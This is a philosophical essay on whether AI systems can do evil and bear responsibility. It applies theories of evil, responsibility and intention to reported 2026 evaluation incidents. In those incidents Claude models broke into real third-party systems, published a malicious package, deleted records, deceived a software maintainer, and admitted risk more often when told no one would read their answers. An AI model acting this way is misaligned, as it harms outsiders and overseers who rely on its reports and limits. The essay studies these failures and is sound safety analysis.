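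### Whether building dangerous AI could be an evil practice

The practice in question is building AI systems that could kill enormous numbers of people, without first knowing how to control them. Most work on AI does not involve this. On Card's terms, the practice is evil only if intolerable harm is a foreseeable result of its normal operation. The evidence about marriage includes countless cases of spousal abuse, but no AI system has yet killed millions of people, so the case for foreseeability here has to rest on theory and on smaller failures.

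Card's earlier wording makes it easier to call a risky practice evil, because it includes harms that "seriously risk" depriving people of the basics. On that wording, a practice that risked millions of lives could be evil even if no one died. Her shorter 2010 definition mentions only harm. Beit-Arie tries to fit the risks of climate change under it by arguing that the threat of losing one's home causes so much fear that it is already an intolerable harm. This is plausible for people on a flooding island, but much less so for most people who live with AI.

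An argument like the one about marriage would focus on how the building of very dangerous AI is organised. Competition can reward companies for releasing systems early, and secrecy can hide warning signs from outsiders. The people who might die cannot opt out. If there are less dangerous ways to get most of the benefits, such as slower development or systems with narrower abilities, the practice has no excuse. Building very dangerous AI could therefore be an evil practice on Card's view, depending on how large the risk is and how good the alternatives are. People who study AI disagree about both.

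Building a powerful AI would almost certainly not be evil on Calder's test, because killing people is not an essential component of it. A company that built one without hurting anybody would have done what it set out to do, and even a machine that nobody could control might be harmless. Only something like a programme to build machines for exterminating a people would count as evil under the test. Calder could still condemn particular developers for what they did, although Calder (2022) argues in *Evil and Feminist Ethics* that Card's theory too readily classes merely wrongful acts as evil.

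But if a practice had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, it would be little comfort that the killing was not essential to it. For this reason, someone who thinks Card was wrong about marriage could still prefer her test to Calder's, and ask whether there is a good enough excuse for each dangerous practice.

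## Whether evil needs a responsible agent, and whether an AI can be one

On Card's theory, the starvation that the paperclip machine causes can be an evil even if only the company's directors did wrong. It is harder to argue that the machine itself did evil, because nearly all philosophers think that only a responsible agent can do evil in the narrow sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hurricanes and rattlesnakes can cause great harm but cannot perform evil actions, because they are not moral agents. A machine might not be a moral agent either.

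### Artificial evil

A few writers deny that evil requires responsibility. In *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (2001) judge an action by its effect on whatever it acts on, which they call the "patient". They borrow their terms from object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of objects that hold data and react to messages. They define an evil action as one or more negative messages that damage, or can damage, the patient's welfare "severely and unnecessarily". They prefer "damage" to "harm" because "harm" suggests a creature with a nervous system, and their patients include databases and programs.

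This definition doesn't mention motive or fault. It even covers floods, since Floridi and Sanders count any system that initiates a change in its environment as an agent. They sort agents by whether humans made them and whether they are autonomous, meaning they have some control over their actions and pursue their own goals without another agent's direct intervention.

| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
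| Autonomous | A person, an animal | A robot, a computer virus |
| Not autonomous | A flood, an earthquake | Traffic, pollution |

Floridi and Sanders add a third category, "artificial evil", to moral and natural evil, to cover the evil that artificial agents produce. They accept that the evils of traffic and pollution are moral evils, because these depend directly on human behaviour. But they compare the makers of an autonomous program to parents, who may share the blame for something their child does but are not normally blamed for everything the child does wrong. On their view, a program can therefore do evil even when nobody, including the program, is morally responsible for it. Their human example is Oedipus, who killed a man without knowing it was his father.

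To identify evil inside computer systems, Floridi and Sanders use an "entropy structure", which ranks a system's possible states from better to worse. Worse states have more entropy. A state is the value of all the system's data, including its software. They call an action good if it never moves the system to a worse state, and evil if it does so from at least one starting state. One can then prove that an action is good, or find a counterexample.

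The drawback is that somebody has to supply the ranking. A program that deletes data might be a virus or useful housekeeping, and Floridi and Sanders accept that deciding which it is requires a value judgement. The proof shows what follows from that judgement but does not support it. The test also omits severity, which their definition requires. Under the test, a program that loses one useful file in one rare situation counts as evil, though they could add that it is less evil than most.

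Aslantatar (2025), in *A new problem of evil?*, also proposes a category of artificial evil, which combines elements of moral and natural evil. Aslantatar asks whether an argument like the free will defence could justify making AI autonomous. That defence holds that God was justified in giving people freedom even though they use it to do harm. The comparison seems weak. Freedom is supposed to be valuable to the people who have it, whereas companies mostly give AI systems autonomy because it is useful to their customers.

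"Artificial evil" is a reasonable name for harm that comes from machines, but it doesn't replace the older division between moral and natural evil, which is based on fault rather than origin. Floridi and Sanders first describe evil as an extreme form of moral wrong, yet a flood can meet their definition, and nobody thinks a flood does wrong. They can count machines as evil only by using the word in a weaker sense that no longer condemns anyone.

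### Excuses and exemptions

If evil in the narrow sense requires responsibility, we need to know what makes an agent responsible. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) starts from how people react to one another. When someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will not resent him in the same way. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and forgiveness "reactive attitudes". They are reactions to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show us, so we can resent someone who is indifferent to us but bears no malice.

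Strawson distinguished two kinds of reasons for giving up resentment. An excuse, such as "He didn't know" or "He was pushed", applies to a particular injury, and we still see the person as a responsible agent. An exemption, such as "He's only a child", suggests that the person is not an appropriate target for resentment at all. We then tend to take what Strawson called the "objective attitude", and see the person as someone to manage, treat or train. He wrote that we can fight or even negotiate with such a person, but cannot quarrel or reason with him.

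The power-grid agent that burned out a line because no record mentioned the fault has an excuse. Someone who says "It's only a machine" is instead claiming an exemption. Safety researchers mostly take the objective attitude to AI because they want to control it, but this doesn't prove that AI is exempt. Strawson noted that we can take the same attitude to normal adults, for reasons of policy or for relief from the strain of dealing with them.

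A machine is not exempt from responsibility just because its program and inputs determine everything it does. Strawson argued that we exempt people because they are incapable of ordinary relationships, not because we have concluded that their behaviour has causes. That incapacity is abnormal, and determinism could not show that everybody is abnormal. The same reasoning removes a common objection to holding machines responsible, though a machine might still be incapable of the relationships Strawson had in mind.

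Smith, in *Gary Watson*, criticises another part of Strawson's view. Strawson explains being responsible in terms of when it is correct to hold someone responsible. Smith thinks we should instead explain when it is correct to hold someone responsible in terms of their being responsible. AI gives us a reason to agree with Smith. People can get angry with chatbots and thank them. A company could design a chatbot to attract more anger and thanks, but it would be odd if this made the chatbot any more responsible.

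Children are a hard case for a simple division between responsible and exempt agents, since we hold them responsible for some things and in some ways. The philosopher David Shoemaker therefore distinguishes three kinds of responsibility, which Wilby (2023), in *Sinful AI*, summarises:

| Kind of responsibility | What it requires | What the indifferent optimiser might have |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The act reflects the agent's deepest cares and commitments | A final goal that explains everything it does |
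| Answerability | The act could be seen as the outcome of a choice that considered alternatives | A comparison of plans, including harmless ones |
| Accountability | The agent is a fitting target of reactive attitudes because of the regard it shows others | Possibly nothing, if it cannot have regard for anyone |

Whether the optimiser is responsible enough to do evil may therefore depend on which kind of responsibility evil requires. Attributability alone seems too little. A rattlesnake's bite reflects its nature, but the snake has not compared biting with other ways of dealing with a hiker. The optimiser also has at least something like answerability. A person who says it still cannot do evil probably thinks that evil requires accountability, a view that can be tested in humans by considering psychopaths.

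### Psychopaths and moral knowledge

Psychopaths tend to be deceitful and impulsive, with shallow emotions and little or no empathy or remorse. They can usually say which acts are wrong, but philosophers disagree about whether they know that those acts are wrong. Under the M'Naghten rules, an old legal test for insanity, a defendant is insane if a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. A woman who attacks her neighbour because she believes he is a demon clearly counts as insane under this test. It is less clear whether a psychopath does if he understands that he is killing a human being and doesn't care.

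Motivational internalists think that anyone who really believes an act is wrong must be at least slightly inclined to avoid it. On their view, a wholly indifferent psychopath knows that society forbids murder but doesn't really believe that murder is wrong. Motivational externalists think that moral knowledge takes only the intellectual ability to tell right from wrong. They see no reason to deny that psychopaths have this ability, since psychopaths are not intellectually deficient.

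If externalists are correct, an AI that labels acts as right or wrong very accurately but is not motivated by the labels would know right from wrong, whereas if internalists are correct, it would know only what humans call wrong. The same dispute affects Marcus Singer's category of ruthless evil, in which the evildoer knows that what he does is evil and does not care. A strict internalist has to say that nobody can be ruthless in this sense without feeling some reluctance.

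Internalism is hard to accept as a theory of who can do evil, because it most readily excuses the people who care least. Wilby points out that we blame a child less because of the child's incapacity, whereas a sociopath's inability to sympathise with anyone seems to make his crimes worse. But our reaction to the sociopath could be a mistake, since we may simply find it easier to feel sorry for a child.

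*Moral responsibility and evil* presents a similar conflict as a paradox. The worse an act is, the more we want to blame whoever did it, but the more we doubt that a sane person could have done it. Its solution relies on the philosopher Gary Watson's view that responsibility has two aspects. An act can reveal a fault in the person who did it, and other people can hold that person to account. A psychopath's murders may reveal a terrible fault even if demanding remorse from him is useless.

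This solution makes it easier to count an indifferent machine's acts as evil, since its killings could show complete disregard for people even if it would be absurd to demand remorse from it. But someone still has to explain why this disregard is a fault in the machine and not just a fact about it, as coldness is a fact about a glacier. The best available explanation is probably that the machine, unlike the glacier, knew what it was doing and compared it with the alternatives.

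### Bad upbringings and trained values

Susan Wolf's story of JoJo, retold in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (Faraci and Shoemaker 2010), is about a man who cares deeply about the wrong things. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, a sadistic dictator. He grows up watching his father and comes to share his values. As an adult, he sends people to prison, torture chambers or their deaths on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers yes.

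JoJo's acts come from his deepest self, yet Wolf doubts that he is responsible. She argues that he is exempt because his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong. His lack of choice about his upbringing would not be enough to exempt him, since nobody chooses the values they grow up with. She therefore adds the condition that a responsible person's deep self must be sane, meaning able to recognise what is valuable. Wolf accepts that many Nazis and slaveholders may also have been less than fully responsible, because their societies gave them mistaken values that they could not help having.

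Faraci and Shoemaker tested whether other people share Wolf's judgement. They gave students at Bowling Green State University one of three versions of the story, with 30 students per version, and asked how blameworthy JoJo was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.8 when the story didn't mention his upbringing and 4.77 when it described his childhood in a country cut off from the world. In the third version, he also spent a year abroad, where he saw leaders treat their people with respect. The average for that version was 4.93, which was not significantly different from 4.77.

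The bad childhood therefore reduced the blame but came nowhere near removing it. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that students thought JoJo should have known better, and argue that not knowing something differs from being unable to know it. Wolf could reply that ordinary opinion may be wrong. She could also point out that the year abroad made little difference, as expected if JoJo could not learn from it, though the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed an effect.

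JoJo resembles the model that Shah and colleagues describe, which sincerely believes that a harmful action is good because it was trained to. If Wolf is right, the model's responsibility depends on whether it can still recognise that its values are mistaken. The fact that engineers chose those values doesn't in itself rule out responsibility, since parents and teachers shape everyone's values. A language model has probably met far more moral argument than JoJo did in his father's palace, so isolation can hardly excuse its mistakes. But it may have learned the arguments only as text to reproduce, in which case they may not have helped it recognise those mistakes any more than the year abroad helped JoJo recognise his.

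Watson's example is Robert Harris, who shot dead two teenage boys in California in 1978 for their car and then ate what was left of their hamburgers. As a child, Harris had been affectionate and good-hearted. His family said that an abusive mother and harsh treatment in youth institutions had turned him into a cold-blooded killer. Watson thought it was hard to consider Harris's whole life and still resent him without ambivalence, because Harris had been a victim too. Watson also wrote that Harris's evil lay partly in "being beyond the boundaries of the moral community".

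The indifferent optimiser prompts little of this ambivalence. No kinder machine existed before its training, so the training did not wrong it as Harris's mother wronged him. A closer parallel would be a company retraining a model that refused to hurt people until it no longer refused. Even then, people might pity the model only if they thought it could suffer or lose something by the change.

Kekes is less willing than Wolf to excuse people. In *Facing Evil* (1990), he argued that much of the evil people do is unchosen but that they can still deserve condemnation for it. In a later version of the argument, which Floridi and Sanders examine, an action is autonomous only if the agent chooses it without being forced, understands its significance, and has judged it better than the alternatives. Many evil actions fail this test, but Kekes still holds the people who do them responsible, so he has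 to reject the usual principle that people are obligated to do only what they can do.

Floridi and Sanders keep the principle and conclude that such people do evil without being responsible for it. Kekes's view fits many people's anger at Harris better, but it implies that people can deserve blame for what they could not have avoided. On Kekes's view, an AI's makers couldn't defend it just by saying that it had no choice. They could still say that it bore no malice, because Kekes also requires malevolence. He can excuse the rattlesnake for the same reason.

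### Wilby on half-integrated machines

Wilby argues that the machines most likely to do extreme evil are those that are only partly responsible. He divides AI into tools, fully autonomous agents and "hybrid" agents in between. Tools are exempt from responsibility, like Strawson's deranged patients, because nobody can have a moral relationship with them. A hybrid agent might be good at working out how to achieve its goals but have only a weak capacity for empathy.

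His argument depends on how much moral capacity different situations require. Helping an exceptionally vulnerable person may take exceptional sympathy, and we don't blame people who lack it. But it takes almost no sympathy to see that one shouldn't torture an innocent person. A sociopath might have an excuse for forgetting to comfort a friend but none for torture, because even his weak regard for others should have been enough to stop him. Similarly, a hybrid AI's lack of empathy makes it more likely to do something terrible, but it still has enough empathy that the act isn't excused.

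A fully autonomous agent, by contrast, would take part in ordinary moral life. Wilby explains that after ordinary wrongdoing, blame can lead to remorse, and remorse to forgiveness and reconciliation. Evil wrecks this process. He therefore recommends integrating AI systems fully into human moral practices instead of partly integrating them and "hoping for the best".

Wilby describes the partial responsibility of such machines inconsistently. In one passage, he says that an AI that is sensitive to harm but has no ends of its own is accountable and answerable, although its acts are not attributable to it. In a later passage, he says that a semi-automated car that swerves onto the pavement is answerable but not accountable, because what it did was not part of its "deep self". But in his own summary of Shoemaker, the deep self is what makes an act attributable, so his reason supports the earlier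 description. The inconsistency matters because a machine with no accountability at all would lack even the weak regard for others that his argument needs.

The same gap affects the indifferent optimiser. If it has no capacity for regard, it cannot meet even a very small demand, and on Wilby's theory it may be exempt. He could reply that the capacity required in the case of killing everyone is so low that understanding that people want to live is enough. But then the theory requires only information, not regard, and even a weapon's targeting system has some information.

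His argument works better against the excuse that morality is too subtle for machines. A model that can discuss hard medical dilemmas competently needs no more moral subtlety to see that it shouldn't poison a reservoir. It may still need to understand what it is doing, which can be hard even when the moral question is simple. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, for instance, much depended on whether it recognised that the systems it could reach were real.

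Full integration also probably does not make evil less likely. Browning's policemen had jobs, families and neighbours, and took part in ordinary moral life before and after they shot people. Integration may make an agent's responsibility clearer without improving its behaviour. Engineers could also easily train a machine to apologise convincingly, which would look like moral repair whether or not the machine felt remorse.

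### The case against responsible AI

In *Moral Zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz argues that a machine that feels nothing cannot be a moral agent, however well it behaves. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that acts just like a responsible person but has no experiences. Véliz thinks that to understand what it means to hurt someone, one must have felt pain. A zombie's values would be only a list of items with numbers for their importance. Since it cannot really value anything, it cannot act for moral reasons, and she thinks the same is true of algorithms.

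One reply to Véliz is that a few people are born unable to feel physical pain, yet they can understand that it is wrong to hurt others. She can answer that these people can reason from their own experience of grief, fear and disappointment. That is a good answer, but it doesn't explain how much experience is necessary, or why very detailed knowledge of how pain affects people could not be enough. Her argument also treats psychopaths and machines differently, because a psychopath knows what pain is like and is indifferent only to other people's. He might therefore be responsible where an unfeeling machine would not be. The argument would not exempt a future AI that had feelings.

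*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) bases the case on commitment instead. A responsible agent must be able to endorse its actions, answer for them or disown them. Keshet argues that this requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. A woman who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is merely broken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it.

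Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then selects one, often partly at random. This randomness doesn't make the model the author of its answer, though getting different answers to the same prompt may look like choice. In Keshet's view, models that write out their reasoning first are only generating more text by the same method. A model may output a claim that people ought to keep promises and later a defense of breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

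Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but the randomness in how a model picks tokens has little bearing on whether it chooses. A developer can make a model always pick the most likely token, and nobody would think this changed how responsible it was. Whether it chooses depends on how it calculates the probabilities. Keshet calls that process statistical, a description that leaves out reasons and promises. But describing a brain as cells exchanging signals leaves them out too, and people still make promises. He allows that meaning may have a physical basis, so he needs a further argument that a model's calculations cannot provide one.

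His account of training is also incomplete. He writes that models learn to predict human text and that sampling happens only after training. But training with ratings, as in Karnofsky's example, uses answers the model itself produced. Many models now also act on computers and receive the results. A model that deletes a record and then checks that it is gone has more contact with what its words refer to than one trained only on text about databases. This doesn't prove that the words mean anything to the model, but it weakens the comparison with a thermometer.

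Keshet's point about commitment is more convincing. Watson suggested that blame is partly a form of communication, which makes sense only if the other party can take it in. A chatbot can apologise fluently, but unless the developer stores the exchange or uses it in training, the apology has no effect on the next conversation. Someone who forgot every promise within an hour would also be a poor target for blame. But better memory could solve this problem, so forgetting is a reason to exempt particular systems from blame, not all machines.

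### Whether it could have done otherwise

Keshet accepts that an action can be free even if it has causes, provided that the agent responds to reasons, but he denies that language models do. Some models' behaviour suggests that they respond to reasons, at least in a limited sense. In Anthropic's reruns, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised it. A lack of permission is a reason to stop, and the model's behaviour changed accordingly. Keshet would call this a statistical correlation, but if every such result gets that answer, it is hard to see how any behavioural evidence could count against his view.

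Smith offers a more useful test of whether someone could have controlled himself, which is what he would have done in slightly different circumstances. Suppose two people do something harmful that they know they should not do. We normally blame the one who could have controlled himself and excuse the one who could not. Watson once doubted that there was any real difference between them, since neither did control himself and nothing seems to explain why the first man failed to use his ability. Smith replies that sometimes there is no further explanation, but that the first man would have controlled himself in many situations very like the actual one, by paying attention or imagining the consequences, while the second would have done so only if he had been a very different person.

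Researchers can run the same model again with small changes, which nobody can do with a murderer's life. Srinivasan and colleagues tested models that checked for missed patients less often in teams than alone. By Smith's test, these models seem to have had an ability that they failed to use. No extra evidence or clearer instruction would lead the indifferent optimiser to spare people for their own sake, and only a different goal would change what it did. It seems to lack the ability altogether, which on Smith's view gives it an excuse.

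A fairly well-behaved model that does something terrible may therefore be a better candidate for responsibility than a machine that never cared about anyone. Wilby's theory suggests the same. But a smoke alarm that usually works would also have worked in many similar situations, and it isn't responsible for a fire it fails to detect. Smith requires the successes to come from the agent's own self-control, so a model that refuses in nine runs out of ten because of random sampling would not qualify. Researchers would need to find out whether the model refused because it recognised what would happen to the victims, or because the request resembled others it was trained to refuse.

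## Whether AI systems have intended the harm they did

An agent can be responsible for a harm it never intended, and some theories of evil depend on whether the harm was intended. A jury infers what a defendant intended partly by imagining what would lead a person to act that way. This method is unreliable for a machine, which may give humanlike explanations without having humanlike reasons. A definition of intention for machines must therefore specify what would count as evidence of intention without assuming a human mind.

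### A test for intention

In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues define an agent as intending an outcome if it would have no reason to act were that outcome going to happen anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it, even if he knows that he will.

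More exactly, let U(a) be the score an agent expects from an action a. The agent intends an outcome if, for some alternative b, U(a) ≤ U(b) once the outcome is certain to follow from b as well.

Suppose the residents near a factory are about to get it shut down, which the AI running it scores as a loss of 100. Poisoning them would lower its score by 5 and prevent the shutdown. The AI in a second factory can save 20 in cooling costs by venting heat over nearby homes, which will kill the people in them. Neither AI's score counts the deaths themselves.

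| Machine | Choice | Score as things stand | Score if the residents will die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Poison the residents | −5 | −5 |
| First | Leave them alone | −100 | 0 |
| Second | Vent the heat | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Pay for cooling | −20 | −20 |

If the residents were going to die anyway, the first machine would do better to leave them alone, so it intends their deaths. The second machine would still do better to vent the heat, so the deaths are a side effect, no matter how clearly it foresees them. It intends the saving, since it would have no reason to vent the heat if cooling were free.

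By this test, the first machine intended the deaths, because the poison would have been pointless if the deaths had already been certain. This holds even if the machine only needed to avoid a shutdown and would have achieved this just as well if everyone had moved away. Ward and colleagues similarly conclude that a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to resist. The test therefore follows the moral philosophers' narrower sense of "intent".

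The test does not distinguish malice from harm intended as a means, since a machine that valued the residents' deaths would also have no reason to poison people who were certain to die. If there were no threat of a shutdown, however, a machine that intended the harm only as a means would leave the residents alone, while a malicious one would still poison them.

The simple test can fail when an agent has several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes. If each benefit is worth 5 to her and the donation costs 6, she gains 9 by giving. Getting one benefit free would be worth only 5, so she would still donate, and the simple test implies that she intends none of them. Getting any two free would be worth 10, so she would not donate. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes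 that would together remove the reason to act if they were guaranteed anyway. By this definition, Alice intends all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter, which she will also receive.

An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not kill him intentionally.

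Because a model's beliefs are hard to examine, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version of the test. An observer guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. In one case, an agent had trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so it had not been trying to get the coin. In another, GPT-4 told a user with symptoms of a heart attack to call for help, but recommended aspirin once the user added that an ambulance was coming. This suggests GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

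The behavioural version matches the definition only for an agent that responds optimally to every change and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. GPT-4 didn't always behave like that. It translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. The extra sentence more likely drew attention to the text's subject, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. An edit meant to change one fact can change several, which is also a problem for experiments on real incidents.

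### Why Anthropic revised its July account

The four break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 are a good test of these ideas because the company could run the same models again. In each one, a Claude model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data in a fictional exercise, and the prompt didn't specify which systems the model could attack.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published at the end of July, covered three of the incidents and blamed mainly the test set-up, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs the test). In their written reasoning, the models often described real systems as simulated, and the company concluded that they had believed this, "arguably reasonably". It was encouraged that the newest of the three models,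 an internal research model, had stopped when it realised that its target was real.

In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said. It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and its researchers had since read the records more closely and rerun parts of the episodes many times, often with edited evidence. Claude Mythos 5's behaviour hardly depended on how real its target looked, and the research model usually didn't stop when they replayed the point where it had originally stopped.

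The revision was justified. If a man says he thought his gun was a toy, a court should consider his statement, but it should also ask whether he would have fired anyway. The new results show that a model's behaviour may not depend on the belief it professes, but they don't prove that the models secretly knew the truth.

### How much each model was at fault

The table gives the degree of fault that best fits each model's main harm, assuming models can be at fault at all.

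| Model | What it took its target to be | Degree of fault | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Recklessness | In reruns, it went ahead even when it admitted that the target might be real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Negligence | It assumed that it had permission and hardly ever questioned this |
| Internal research model | Part of a simulation, until it recognised a real company | Negligence | It checked whether the network was real but misread the evidence |
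| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Negligence | It rarely considered that the target might belong to an outsider |

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if the internet was real, publishing its malicious package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026. When real security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

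To see whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each piece on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the original model had clearly done so for only about 1%. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies did not see the earlier context, including the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access. It was reasonable for the original model to take that context into account when interpreting the evidence.

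The reruns are stronger evidence of recklessness. Researchers returned to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and made the network look more obviously real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took steps outside the test environment in about 45% of them, as it had before. If it had acted only because it thought nobody could be hurt, it should have acted less often as it became less sure of this. When the output included an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan, though in 22% of these reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It was apparently willing to risk harming outsiders, but not to go ahead once the harm was certain. On the six degrees of fault, this is recklessness rather than harm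 foreseen as a side effect.

The model's answers to questions were less consistent. In one exchange, it gave a 5% probability that its target was a real outside system. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called this figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%. Overall, when it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. It also admitted possible harm more often, in 27% of cases rather than 13%, when told that the people running the test would not read its answer.

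Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, apparently about whether it had permission. When researchers paused its run and asked about the target, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission. In reruns, it acted against the company's site in about 69% of cases. A record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the figure to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only involved reading. When a message in the user's name prohibited access, the model stopped completely.

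Opus 4.7 resembles a locksmith who breaks into the wrong house because he thinks the owner hired him. He intends to break in, but not to do so without permission. Anthropic calls the behaviour reckless because the model attacked a system it believed was real. But breaking into a real system isn't wrong if its owner has agreed to a test, so the model's fault depends on how it treated the question of permission. It raised that question in only 1.5% of reruns, which points to negligence. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it always conceded that nobody had, although the wording of the question may have encouraged that answer. The case for negligence is weakest for the records it deleted, because permission to test a company's security doesn't normally include permission to delete its customers' accounts.

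The research model took more care than either of the others. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before concluding that it was on a sealed copy. It later stopped, which in July looked like evidence of good values. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It never backed away when they replaced the real company's name with an invented one, and always did when they began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. The real name therefore made some difference, but it was probably luck that the model stopped in the original run.

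Even a reliable habit of stopping would not have excused what the research model had already done. It is probably less at fault than Mythos 5, because it investigated the risk and acted on the answer it reached. It resembles Simons's manufacturer, who studies a danger carefully and gets the answer wrong. But its investigation was biased. Separate copies of the model read 66% of the evidence as signs of a real network, while the original read only 31% of it that way. If it still suspected that real people might be affected when it attacked, it was reckless too.

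The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its assigned target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it tried to give up seven more times. It then attacked a third party's system and read one person's private information. It considered that the target might be unrelated to the exercise in only 1% of its recorded thoughts. Its attempts to quit reduce its fault but don't remove it, because it could have done nothing. Anthropic has not yet rerun this incident, so this judgment is provisional.

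### Evidence from inside the models

Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity instead of its words, to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. One tool describes this activity in ordinary English. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated at 234 steps. At 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real, although nothing in the nearby text did. A second tool compares the activity with the pattern that usually precedes a particular word. It found traces of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar control text.

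This is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and it gave no such signal at four-fifths of the steps. The second tool found only a small difference, and a trace of "perhaps" may not reflect doubt about the network. The first tool also described some of Mythos 5's answers as attempts to justify carrying on, but the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the tool may have been describing that text rather than a hidden purpose behind it.

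The company considers these results inconclusive on their own. They would matter a great deal to a charge of lying, which depends on what the model believed. Their weaknesses do less to undermine the charge of recklessness, because it is based mainly on what the model did when the evidence changed.

### How often the behaviour recurs

One run is weak evidence of how a model tends to behave, so Anthropic built simulated exercises in which a model could succeed only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

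The gap is large enough to suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually willing to cause harm, but the rates probably overstate how often this would happen elsewhere, because another AI system was running the exercises and trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful action, Mythos 5 also described something as fake, and in these exercises it was right that the people weren't real. In 76% of these runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

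The newer models may also have behaved better partly because they suspected that someone was testing their conduct. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's internal checks found signs that this suspicion had influenced a choice in 35% of audit records for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The effect depends on the kind of test a model thinks it is in, since it may attack if it thinks it is in a hacking game but hold back if it thinks researchers are checking its ethics.

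### A case closer to intended harm

None of the four incidents suggests malice. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. When researchers told the research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it always stopped within four turns of losing its original target. It would have had a reason to continue if it had been trying to hurt the outsiders.

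The AI systems did aim at some of what they did, however. Mythos 5 used leaked credentials to get into a security company's database. It would have had no reason to do this if it had already had access, so by Ward and colleagues' test, it intended to get in. But like Louis, who didn't know whom he had hit, it may not have intended what made the act wrong, which was breaking into a real company's database. The fifteen systems that installed its package were not its targets, so what happened to them was a side effect.

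The motives looked similar in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how their test was scored, and that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

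A separate incident in the same month came closer to intended harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to trick the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

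The model clearly deceived the maintainer to get the code accepted, because it would have had no reason to do so if acceptance had been certain. The remaining question is whether it thought it was deceiving a person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the episode with simulated responses. To the summary from which the model resumed its work, they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With only about four, the model usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm someone real and was out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

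If the model understood this information while it was acting, it used harm to a real person as a means, which is worse than recklessness. But a model might answer a direct question correctly without having considered the same information when it made its plans, just as someone can know that a friend is allergic to nuts and still serve him a walnut cake. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The evidence for intended harm is stronger here than in the other incidents, but not conclusive.

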